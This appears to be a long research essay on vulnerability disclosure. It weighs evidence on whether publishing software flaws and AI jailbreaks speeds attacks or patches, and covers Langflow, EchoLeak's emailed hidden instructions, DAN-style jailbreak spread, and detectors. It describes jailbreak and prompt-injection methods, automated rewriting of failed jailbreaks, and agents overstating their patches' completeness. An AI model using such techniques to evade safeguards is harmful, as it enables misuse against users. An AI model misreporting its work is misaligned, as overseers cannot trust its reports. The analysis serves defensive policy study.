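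The timing of exploits suggests that their writers pay attention to the publication of flaws. According to Bilge and Dumitras, Stefan Frei's 2009 doctoral thesis found that 94% of the exploits in three public archives appeared within 30 days after the flaw became public. But archives contain many demonstrations that nobody uses in an attack. Bilge and Dumitras looked at actual attacks and found that, of the flaws attackers first exploited after publication, 42% were attacked within 30 days.

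The archives also omit exploits that attackers keep to themselves. Public databases listed a release date for exploit code for only four of the 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. All four dates were within a day of the flaw's publication, although attackers had already been using working exploits for 8 to 30 months. Someone relying on the public record would have concluded that publication led to the exploits.

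Ransbotham and colleagues looked at another kind of technical detail, the patterns that intrusion detection systems use to recognize attacks. If a pattern for a flaw existed on the day the flaw became public, the risk of exploitation was about 2.4 times as high over the whole period and 5.7 times as high in the first week. They suggest that attackers study the patterns to learn how the flaw works. But security companies probably write patterns first for the flaws they most expect attackers to use. Early patterns would also make early attacks more visible even if attackers ignored the patterns, because a detection system can't raise an alert about an attack until it has a pattern for it.

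### Whether publicity produces patches

Supporters of full disclosure accept some extra attacks in return for faster patches. In their 2005 paper *An empirical analysis of vendor response to disclosure policy*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used CERT/CC's records and the SecurityFocus database to test whether disclosure speeds up patching. They concluded that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches earlier, and that vendors patched flaws disclosed by CERT/CC faster than other flaws.

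This agrees with the deadline models, in which a vendor works faster when publication is near. The CERT/CC result is harder to interpret because vendors may be responding to CERT/CC's deadlines and reputation, or CERT/CC may handle more serious flaws, which vendors would have patched quickly anyway.

Publishing a flaw doesn't always lead to a patch. In the honeypot sample, the flaws that were public but unpatched had typically been public for more than two years, and their number stayed between 78 and 80 throughout the study. Some of the vendors in the sample had gone out of business and could no longer issue patches. Others presumably judged the flaws unimportant. Disclosure can therefore speed up patching on average while a large group of flaws stays unfixed. For those flaws, full disclosure does harm, and its only benefit is that it warns users.

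A faster patch is also not necessarily better. Bilge and Dumitras cite an earlier study suggesting that more than 10% of security patches contain bugs, which is one reason customers delay installing them. None of these studies measured whether publicity makes patches worse. That question matters more for jailbreaks, which are harder to patch completely.

### How often attackers already know

Publication adds least to misuse when attackers already have the flaw. In Ozment's count of the finders Microsoft credited, 7.7% of flaws had more than one finder before the patch, but the count excluded attackers. The honeypots, which give a partial view of attackers, recorded attempts to exploit 28% of the secret flaws before publication. These attempts came about 250 days before publication on average.

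The two rates differ partly because Ozment counted people who reported the same flaw to the same company, usually within three months, while the honeypots could detect an attacker more than a year before publication. The honeypot rate is also very uncertain, since 28% of 38 flaws is only about 11. Some of the matching traffic may have been aimed at older flaws that resembled the secret ones, and some attackers may have learned of a flaw through a leak. Neither rate quite measures what a finder needs to know, the chance that an attacker will independently find a particular flaw before it would otherwise get fixed.

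The damage attackers do before a flaw is published also matters. In the Symantec data, secret exploitation lasted between 19 days and 30 months, and averaged 312 days. The durations for older flaws are probably underestimates, because the records began only in February 2008. Rescorla had expected secret exploitation to stay limited, and for most of the flaws it did. Before publication, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached a combined total of only 236 of the 11 million computers.

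The other three reached nearly two million computers. The Conficker worm used one of these flaws, and another was among those used by Stuxnet, the worm that attacked industrial control systems. Measured by the number of computers affected, leaving a flaw unpublished therefore usually did little harm but occasionally did a great deal, and an average would describe neither case. This count also understates the harm from targeted attacks, since a spy may need only one machine.

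These figures are incomplete. The method missed 24 secretly exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts had already identified, mostly because the malicious files changed form, arrived inside documents or targeted very few organisations.

The longer-term version of the rediscovery question is whether finding and fixing flaws eventually makes them scarcer. Ozment and Schechter (2006) concluded in *Milk or Wine* that disclosure does improve a system's security, according to Bilge and Dumitras. Rescorla had earlier found no strong evidence of this in a more limited data set. Jailbreak prompts are unlikely to become scarce soon if FAR.AI's estimate of more than 100 million combinations is even roughly right, though developers might still exhaust the underlying techniques.

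### Many flaws at once

Some software vendors release many patches together on a fixed schedule. This lets customers plan one round of testing and installation, but it also gives attackers a batch of flaws to study while customers are still testing and installing the patches.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides the closest evidence on which effect is larger. Full disclosure had a greater effect on attacks in periods when people reported more flaws overall. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target these busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention.

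This finding is a better argument against publishing unpatched flaws when defenders are overloaded than against scheduled releases. Customers can prepare for a planned patch day, unlike a busy period, and vendors who publish on a schedule have already written the patches. For AI, the finding suggests that releasing dozens of jailbreaks at once could do more harm than releasing the same number over several months, particularly if a small team has to fix them all, but the software data is only weak evidence for this. The developer of a hosted model has little reason to bundle its own patches, because its customers don't have to install them.

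### Why published flaws are a biased sample

Finders choose which jailbreaks to publish, and this selection problem can bias comparisons between published and privately reported jailbreaks in either direction. If finders publish the jailbreaks they consider harmless and report the dangerous ones privately, a researcher would see less serious misuse of the published ones. That difference would come from the finders' judgement and would not show that publication is safe.

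Ransbotham and colleagues found that software flaws disclosed through a market differed from other flaws. Of 13,249 flaws from 2006 and 2007, 345 came through a market. The odds that a flaw came through a market were less than half as high if attackers could exploit it over a network, and about a sixth as high if it involved a failure to check input. Market flaws were therefore more likely to need local access to a computer, which makes them harder to attack from afar, so they might have attracted fewer attacks regardless of how they were disclosed.

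The researchers adjusted for these features, but the database didn't record how valuable the likely victims were, how reliable an exploit would be or whether criminals had already started discussing the flaw. The recorded features explained only a small part of which flaws went to market, so unrecorded ones could have had a large influence.

Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after publication controls for fixed differences between flaws, such as how hard each is to exploit. But attacks can also cause publication. Ransbotham and colleagues note that security professionals discovered many flaws only because attackers were already exploiting them. If somebody publishes a warning because attacks are increasing, the warning will appear to have caused the increase.

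A more convincing study would use publication dates unrelated to the danger of the flaw, such as dates set by an accidental leak or a conference deadline. None of the studies above had such dates. Their agreement that publication makes attacks happen sooner is still some evidence, because they used different data and have different weaknesses. They agree much less about how publication affects the total number of attacks.

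### What carries over to jailbreaks

The finding that full disclosure brings attacks forward should carry over to jailbreaks, because it requires only that some attackers read what finders publish and act on it. But the delays in the software data are a poor guide to how quickly this happens. An attacker in 2003 usually had to write or obtain a program, while someone who sees a jailbreak prompt can paste it into a chatbot immediately. Software exploitation has also become much faster since 2003.

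Whether the finding that attacks also end sooner applies to AI models depends on the developer. When Bilge and Dumitras wrote their paper, Symantec was still detecting attacks through 58% of the antivirus signatures for the 18 flaws they studied, years after some of the flaws became public. Customers who hadn't installed patches gave attackers a reason to continue. Attacks on a hosted model could end much more abruptly, because the developer can patch it centrally for every customer. Old copies of an open-weight model can stay in use indefinitely, so attackers could still have a reason to continue.

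But attacks can continue on a hosted model too if the patch blocks only the published wording. Researchers who searched the logs only for that wording would see misuse stop after the patch and could conclude that the patch had worked, even if attackers had just reworded the prompt. To repeat Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison properly, researchers would have to recognise the technique in new wording, which is harder than matching a known attack pattern.

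Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models cause a similar measurement problem. In one company's logs, attacks would appear to end when it patched its model, even if the same people carried on with a competitor's. The software studies mostly follow one flaw at a time, so they also miss attackers who switch targets, but moving to another chatbot takes less effort than learning to exploit a different program.

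The finding that a patch helps attackers applies mainly to software that customers install. When a developer changes a hosted model, attackers can test which prompts it now refuses, but they don't receive the new code or have many unpatched copies to attack.

In both the honeypot study and the market study, attackers exploited only about one published software flaw in eight, but they may not ignore most published jailbreaks in the same way. Building an exploit takes work, so attackers choose the flaws they expect to be worth the effort. Trying a published prompt takes almost no effort, so more people probably try it, though many of them may be curious and do no harm.

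The software evidence applies most directly to AI vulnerabilities in products that customers run themselves, such as a coding assistant on a company's own machines. As with other software, customers have to install the patches, some delay, and attackers can study what changed.

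## Security flaws in AI products and the shrinking time to exploit

Many companies now run AI agents, model servers and assistants that can read their files and use their passwords. Finders and vendors handle flaws in these products much like other software flaws. Coordinated disclosure usually ends with an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Most published flaws also get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. This process leaves dated records, which rarely exist for jailbreaks.

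Attackers have started to target AI products. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, identified 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, and 28 of them were in AI systems (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

### Langflow and EchoLeak

Langflow is a free tool for building chatbots and agents by connecting blocks on a screen. In February 2026, the researcher Aviral Srivastava found that an attacker could run code on a Langflow server without logging in. By his own account on HackerNoon, he reported the flaw privately on 25 February, and the maintainers replied about two weeks later, after a couple of reminders, and added a fix to the public source code the same day. They first closed the advisory without publishing it, but Srivastava persuaded them that users needed the warning.

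The security company Sysdig set up honeypots running vulnerable copies of Langflow and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory came out (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Nobody had yet posted exploit code on GitHub. Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part of the program and explained the flaw. Some of the attackers later stole passwords and access keys.

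Sysdig set up its honeypots only after the advisory, so they can't rule out earlier attacks, and the fix had already been visible in the public code for a week. But the honeypots ran for hours before anyone attacked them, and then four addresses sent the same attack within 35 minutes. This pattern looks more like a response to the advisory than a campaign already under way.

Users could do little in those 20 hours because, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) noted, the fix existed only in a development version. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan tested version 1.8.2, which the release notes and the US National Vulnerability Database presented as fixed, and could still take it over (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). The security vendor Penligent dates the first properly fixed release to 14 April. Even users who updated promptly therefore stayed vulnerable for four weeks, and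 some of them thought they were safe.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May, and completed the fix before Aim published its findings in June.

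| | Langflow | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 25 February 2026 | January 2025 |
| First fix | 10 March, in the source code only | April 2025, incomplete |
| Public advisory | 17 March (16 March in Srivastava's timeline) | 11 June 2025 |
| First known attack | 18 March | None known |
| Complete fix available to users | 14 April | By 11 June 2025 |

Secrecy seems to have worked for EchoLeak, but the evidence is limited. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* relies on Microsoft's assurance that the flaw affected no customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation, but only three days after publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A victim might not have noticed an attack, since Copilot could hide where its instructions came from.

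The embargo also kept other companies from learning about the flaw until June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle a new kind of flaw. He believes other companies' agents share the underlying weakness of processing trusted and untrusted text together, and Aim hoped publication would alert those companies.

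The main difference between the cases is how the fix reached users. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, so EchoLeak no longer worked by the time attackers read about it. Langflow's maintainers disclosed the flaw in their software while nearly every copy was still vulnerable.

The finder of a flaw can lose control of when its details are published. In April 2025 the security company Horizon3 released full details of an earlier Langflow flaw because somebody else had already published an exploit, as Sunkavally (2025) explains in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Srivastava later found the 2026 flaw by studying how the maintainers had fixed the earlier one and looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, which an attacker could also have done.

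### How time to exploit has changed

The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, which is negative if exploitation usually comes first. VulnCheck instead reports the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day the CVE was published. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) treats that day as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw.

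| Period | Mandiant: average days from patch to exploitation | VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of CVE publication |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018–19 | 63 | |
| 2021–22 | 32 | |
| 2023 | 5 | |
| 2024 | −1 | 23.6% |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 29% |
| First half of 2026 | | 23.4% |

The figures up to 2023 appear in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the later ones in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

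Mandiant's series doesn't prove that attackers now quickly exploit anything published. The average can be negative only if some attackers exploited flaws before a patch existed, and many of them will have found the flaw themselves or bought it. Publication didn't help those attackers. A few extreme cases can also change the average a lot. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant left 15 unusually slow cases out of its 2023 figure, and including them would have raised it from 5 days to 47.

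The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, hasn't risen steadily. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

VulnCheck's 2026 data are more useful for judging the effects of publication. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, a newly published flaw became less likely to be exploited early. Attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which Garrity describes as in line with the two previous years, while the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months.

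Other companies' figures look more alarming. Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed high-severity flaws roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. Sysdig cites a project's estimate that the median time to exploit was only hours by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's 80 days unless the two measure very different things. All these figures depend on someone noticing the first attack and reporting its date.

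Exploitation has probably sped up, but disclosure accounts for less of the change than the headline figures suggest. Langflow's 20-hour delay is better treated as a warning about easily exploited flaws in exposed servers than as typical.

### What AI adds

An attacker can use an advisory to learn roughly where a flaw is, and a patch to see which lines of code the vendor changed. Turning that information into a working attack used to take a skilled person hours or weeks of reading and testing. An AI agent can compare the old and new code, write a possible exploit, run it on a test copy of the software, and use any error messages to revise it and try again. It can also work on many advisories at once.

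Testing how well agents do this is easier than measuring how often criminals use them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. The agents had to produce both an exploit and a repair for each flaw, using the same crash diagnostics.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
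|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

The attack figures are high, but an attack counted as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw. Breaking into a real company takes more than that. The agents may also have seen some of the exploits or fixes in training.

To avoid the training problem, Heldt and colleagues tested agents in five more software environments whose flaws had no public advisory or fix. Agents received partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60, depending on the environment, and average repair scores from 0 to 0.50. Attackers did better in three environments and defenders in two. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average attack score, 0.60, but scored only 0.22 on repairs.

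The difference between these scores and the 96% doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because the two sets of flaws differ in difficulty, scoring and the models used. Heldt and colleagues say that their comparison can't isolate disclosure. A smaller experiment comes closer to doing so. It gave some agents hints about where in the source code the flaw was, a kind of detail that advisories often include. In seven matched attack attempts using GPT-6 Sol, the hints improved one score, lowered two and left four unchanged. In nine matched repairs, they improved one and left the rest unchanged. These results are far too few to show that such details are harmless, but they don't support the idea that the details mainly help attackers.

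Evidence from real attacks is also thin. Sysdig doesn't show that the Langflow attackers used AI. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant saw attackers using AI during 2025 but doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and linked much of the year's growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. However, most of these observations are from 2025, and the agents have improved since.

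AI can also write patches faster, but this may not cancel out the attackers' advantage, because a patch can stop the first exploit without removing the flaw. When Heldt and colleagues ran further exploits after a defending agent had stopped the original one, at least one of them succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. In some of these intervals the agent was still partway through its work, so the failure rate for finished patches could be different.

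In a harsher test, the attacking agent could read the defender's patch and keep trying. It won 115 of 117 rounds, but that overstates how often it got around a working patch, because it also won if the patch broke the program. In one round that the researchers reviewed closely, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way past it. The defending agents also overrated their own work. In the nonpublic environments, nine of the 12 repairs they described as complete received less than full marks.

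For a maintainer in a hurry, this means that an AI-written patch needs testing against attacks other than the one in the report.

### The flood of reports

The maintainers who write and check patches are also receiving many more reports. At first, many of the AI-generated reports were worthless, and maintainers called them "slop". Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) report in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations, that the quality improved markedly a few months into 2026. Better reports are good for security in the long run, but a plausible report takes longer to deal with than an obviously silly one.

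Many of the reports are duplicates. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people finding the same problem at about the same time, because they point the same tools at the same code. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to work out which reports are new before they can fix anything. The guide asks finders to include a demonstration, a proposed patch and tests with each report, and suggests that AI could help sort the duplicates.

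Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI, gives some idea of the gap between finding flaws and resolving them. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings in May 2026. When Garrity wrote his report, he could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. More than 150 findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. Garrity takes this as a sign of hype, but the totals alone can't show whether the cause is overloaded maintainers or a large share of false or trivial findings, since either would produce much the same numbers.

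AI-discovered flaws don't so far seem more dangerous than others. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. But many of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, and exploitation often comes months or years later.

The public databases are also struggling to keep up. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST stopped promptly adding details to most entries in the National Vulnerability Database, giving priority to flaws that have been exploited and flaws in software that the government uses or considers critical. Customers use those details to decide what to patch first, so an error like the one in the Langflow entry can mislead them.

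None of these sources measures how many patches the extra reports delayed. The Langflow maintainers' two-week silence may have had nothing to do with workload; they told Srivastava that the security process was new to them. Still, handling duplicate reports takes time that maintainers could spend on fixes.

### Shorter embargoes or longer silence

Some people conclude from this that embargoes should be shorter. If a dozen finders can discover the same flaw in the same week, an attacker with the same tools can too, and each extra day of secrecy protects users less. Ozment's estimate of rediscovery dates from a time when finders worked mostly by hand. On 10 February, two weeks before Srivastava's report on Langflow, Levin (2026) described in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* a critical flaw that an AI tool had found in the same feature. It may or may not have been the same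 flaw, but someone else was clearly examining that feature.

The opposite conclusion is that finders should withhold details for longer after a patch, because users install it late. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to deploy patches at about 20 days. If attackers need 20 hours to exploit a flaw, most organisations will still be unpatched when attacks begin. Even withholding the details for 20 days would leave about half of them unpatched at publication.

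These recommendations are compatible, since an embargo applies before a patch and silence after it. A vendor could face a short deadline and still publish only a brief warning at first. But silence after a patch works badly for open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code and AI makes it easier to check every change for a hidden security fix. Users who don't know that an update matters also have less reason to install it. Srivastava made this argument when the Langflow maintainers closed their advisory, saying that without a CVE, automated tools would not have warned the projects that depended on Langflow.

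Limited disclosure is probably the better compromise for software that customers install. An advisory can identify the flaw as critical, list the affected versions and describe how to block access to the vulnerable feature without explaining how to exploit it. Leaving out that explanation wouldn't have stopped attackers who read Langflow's code, but it might have delayed those who read only the advisory. Users would also have needed a fixed release. A short embargo is of little use if it ends before users have a safe version to install, and the Langflow case supports that conclusion more strongly than it supports any particular embargo length.

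After a company patches a hosted product such as Copilot, the case for keeping the flaw secret depends on whether other companies' products still have the same flaw. Telling those companies privately would be better than leaving them to find out from the press, as makers of similar agents had to with EchoLeak.

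## How published jailbreaks spread and are copied

Researchers have tracked jailbreaks across forums and websites fairly closely, especially during 2023. They know less about copycat use, because they can rarely tell who used those jailbreaks or whether the users needed them. They know almost nothing about how much harm resulted.

### The first year

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way.

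*Do Anything Now* is named after an early jailbreak known as DAN. The first version in its data appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted five terms related to jailbreaking in about 66,000 posts from two Reddit forums that March, and most of the mentions were of DAN.

People edited jailbreaks as they passed them on. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of jailbreak prompts and sorted similar prompts into 131 groups, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts.

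| | Small groups | 11 largest groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of forums and sites | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts sharing them | 2 | 24 |
| Average days in circulation | 42 | 208 |
| Average success rate in tests | 64% | 69% |
| Share of tested prompts that succeeded over 95% of the time | 12% | 27% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread jailbreaks that work and drop those that don't. In the table, very effective prompts were about twice as common in the large groups, which gives this some support. But the average success rates are close, and some very effective jailbreaks never became popular. A developer who watches only the most widely shared prompts would miss those.

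The success rates are for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and they overstate the jailbreaks' effect. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the test questions without a jailbreak, because the test covered subjects such as legal and financial advice, on which it often answered questions anyway. Jailbreaks made a much larger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

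Of 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, but 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models, which suggests that people were rewriting them to get past new safeguards.

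A jailbreak today can still have one dedicated developer and a large audience. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) describe a popular Claude jailbreak that one self-described independent tester distributes through GitHub, Reddit and his own website. He has released several versions, including a different one for Claude Opus 5.5. A Reddit forum where people discuss the jailbreak gets 37,000 visitors a week but only 148 contributions, or 250 visitors for each. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how many people see a jailbreak. Blocking one published wording may also achieve little if its developer can offer the same audience a replacement.

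Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long the text stayed online, not how long the prompt kept working. The tests used versions of the models from March 2023, and most of the prompts the researchers retested failed against the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November.

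Some jailbreaks spread slowly because their users wanted to keep them private. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord users had asked each other not to post these prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They evidently expected publicity to shorten a jailbreak's useful life, which is some support for the argument that publication leads to patches. The delay also shows that people were using these jailbreaks privately for months before the public saw them.

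### Copying in real conversations

The most direct evidence of copying comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). *WildChat* (2024) reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in the collection were exact copies of prompts circulating online. It examined the seven most prominent ones. The most successful of these produced a response that automated filters flagged as toxic or unsafe 71% of the time.

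So publication clearly affected what people typed into ChatGPT. Exact matching probably understates the effect, because it misses copies that users reworded. It also can't show how many of these people would otherwise have written their own jailbreak, used a different one or given up. The filters are a crude measure of harm too, since they may flag a lewd story and pass a politely worded answer that helps someone commit fraud.

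In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including WildChat. In the WildChat data, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, but that of the chatbot's responses fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, which they attribute to model updates.

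People published jailbreaks throughout this period, and this may have increased misuse even though the toxicity of users' messages stayed stable. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's language was toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition includes rude banter but misses a polite request for help with a weapon. They also tracked general trends and did not test whether anything changed after a particular jailbreak was published.

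They conclude that publication could be dangerous. Jailbreak attempts in their data were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even among people who had gathered at a hacking conference to test chatbots. They infer that ordinary users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication, and warn that researchers could change that by publishing more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a similar concern about people who can apply knowledge but not discover it.

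The data do little to support this concern, though it is reasonable. The measures cover features such as length, vocabulary and readability, but a short, plain message can still be ingenious. WildChat also contains many copied prompts, so it doesn't show what users could have devised if no jailbreaks had been published.

### Whether copycats could have written their own

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Don't Listen To Me* by asking 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated themselves as knowing little about jailbreaking, and the other half as knowing more. Participants received no example jailbreaks and could try as often as they liked.

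Thirty-nine of the 46 novices started by typing the request as it was, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Twenty-one then made small changes, which also failed. But some novices went on to devise jailbreaks that worked, including a kind of pretext that didn't match any of the patterns Yu and colleagues had found in 448 published prompts. Everyone who tried that pretext got at least one detailed answer. Other novices got only refusals.

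Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. They chart the novices' scores but don't state what share succeeded, so the study doesn't show what proportion of would-be misusers need somebody else's jailbreak, which is the most important figure here.

That proportion would also vary with the model and the request. The task was easy, since requests for misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind when Yu and colleagues tested published jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 was also much easier to jailbreak than the best-defended models of 2026. Someone who got GPT-3.5 to invent a news story might still fail to get answers about biological weapons from a model whose safety classifiers screen for such questions.

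Publishing another jailbreak adds little when a model's safeguards are weak, but when they are strong, it gives nearly all readers something they couldn't have obtained alone. FAR.AI's random combinations of public methods failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a universal jailbreak for either model would probably attract more copycat use, in the strict sense, than another one for Grok 4.5.

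Most of the more experienced participants imitated published jailbreaks, often reusing their keywords. (The paper reports this as 41 participants, or 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.) The more experienced participants also succeeded more often than the novices and got more detailed answers. Knowing the published prompts may have helped them, but so may practice, and the participants rated their own knowledge. A better experiment would give a randomly chosen half of the novices access to a prompt collection and compare the two halves.

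Automation could reduce the need for copying. Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in the experiment and had one language model rewrite them repeatedly while another judged the results. Of these, 729 (95%) worked within 100 rounds. A person with such a tool needs much less skill. But the tool started from sentences taken from existing jailbreaks, so it depended on earlier publication. Participants who were merely allowed to ask ChatGPT for help did not do significantly better than those who worked alone.

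### How popular attacks change over months

The jailbreaks in circulation seem to change slowly enough for developers to learn from studying published ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 universal jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

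Retraining the detector each week on new prompts, using its own guesses about which were jailbreaks, raised the share of jailbreaks it caught over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%. The retrained detector flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This suggests that a developer can keep up with gradual changes in published jailbreaks with little effort, as long as the first version of the detector is good.

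The retrained detector did worse on completely new methods, catching only 10% and 14% of successful jailbreaks from two automated attack methods missing from its training data. A separate system, which checked whether a suspicious prompt could make a model answer several kinds of harmful question, caught 51% and 79%. So a maintained classifier may already block a new variation on a familiar technique when somebody posts it, but publishing a new technique gives attackers more of an advantage.

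About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset are simulated, although it is described as "real user interactions". The simulated uses draw on 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users could vote on which jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random for each day. Half the time they favoured prompts with many votes, assuming that novices choose what is popular, and half the time they favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly, assuming that experienced users follow trends. Both assumptions are sensible, but the simulated data is less realistic than records of actual use would be.

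The method also treats each JailbreakChat prompt as first appearing on the day its vote total peaked. This leaves out the earlier days, which matter most for disclosure, so the data can't show how quickly people took up a jailbreak after someone posted it. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so some of the later change may come from votes moving between old prompts. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade their detector, and a real attacker might force faster changes.

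### What prompt collections change

Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from prompt-sharing websites. Jailbreaks had usually reached these sites after appearing on Reddit or Discord, with an average delay of 23 days. Later, people began to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it as a service on a website, which means users don't have to copy anything. They used the forums more for advertising.

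General-purpose jailbreaks probably grew less than this shift suggests. Piet and colleagues relabelled 2,674 prompts from a larger version of the same dataset and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 from the website FlowGPT as role-play stories, often written to produce explicit content. Much of what moved to the websites may therefore have been sexual role-play.

Jailbreak collections still make several things easier for an attacker, the simplest being search. Someone looking for a jailbreak on a forum has to read long threads, many about prompts that no longer work, while a collection puts the candidates on one page.

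A collection can also show which jailbreaks are worth trying. Shen and colleagues report that comments on jailbreak posts are often about whether the prompt works. Novices can't easily judge this themselves. JailbreakChat listed the prompts with the highest vote totals first. Ranking prompts this way probably helps novices more than adding another hundred would, since they only need one that works.

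More skilled users can build new jailbreaks from the tactics in a collection. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an earlier system, WildTeaming, that randomly combined harmful requests with tactics from a public set of more than 13,000. WildTeaming's developers had gathered these tactics from the internet. The system outperformed competing attack methods on a standard test. Its strength comes from the number of possible combinations, so a single post could not support this approach.

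A large collection also makes automated testing worthwhile. When a company releases a new model, an attacker can run every prompt against it and keep the few that succeed. Developers can do the same before the release, and Shen and colleagues offer their collection partly for this purpose. They planned to make it public and update it twice a year. Developers could also run these tests if researchers shared the prompts privately, so this defensive benefit doesn't by itself require a public collection.

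None of these studies separates the effect of a collection from the effect of the original posts, so it is unknown how much extra misuse collections cause. Researchers could try to use the 23-day delay to separate the two, by checking chat logs for a second increase in use when a jailbreak moved from a forum to a website. Even then, the prompts people add to a collection are likely to be ones already gaining popularity.

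### Measuring misuse before and after publication

These studies also do not compare misuse before and after a particular jailbreak became public. They measure posts, votes, visitors and copied text, which can all rise without an increase in harm. Visitors to a jailbreak forum may never try a jailbreak. People who do try one may be amusing themselves, writing erotica or checking whether a rumour is true, and some are researchers or employees of the company that made the model.

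The same measures can also miss serious misuse. Shen and colleagues covered six Discord servers, chosen from the largest in a public directory under "ChatGPT". A criminal group sharing a jailbreak in a private chat would not appear there. People with the worst intentions have the most reason to hide, so public data probably underrepresent them.

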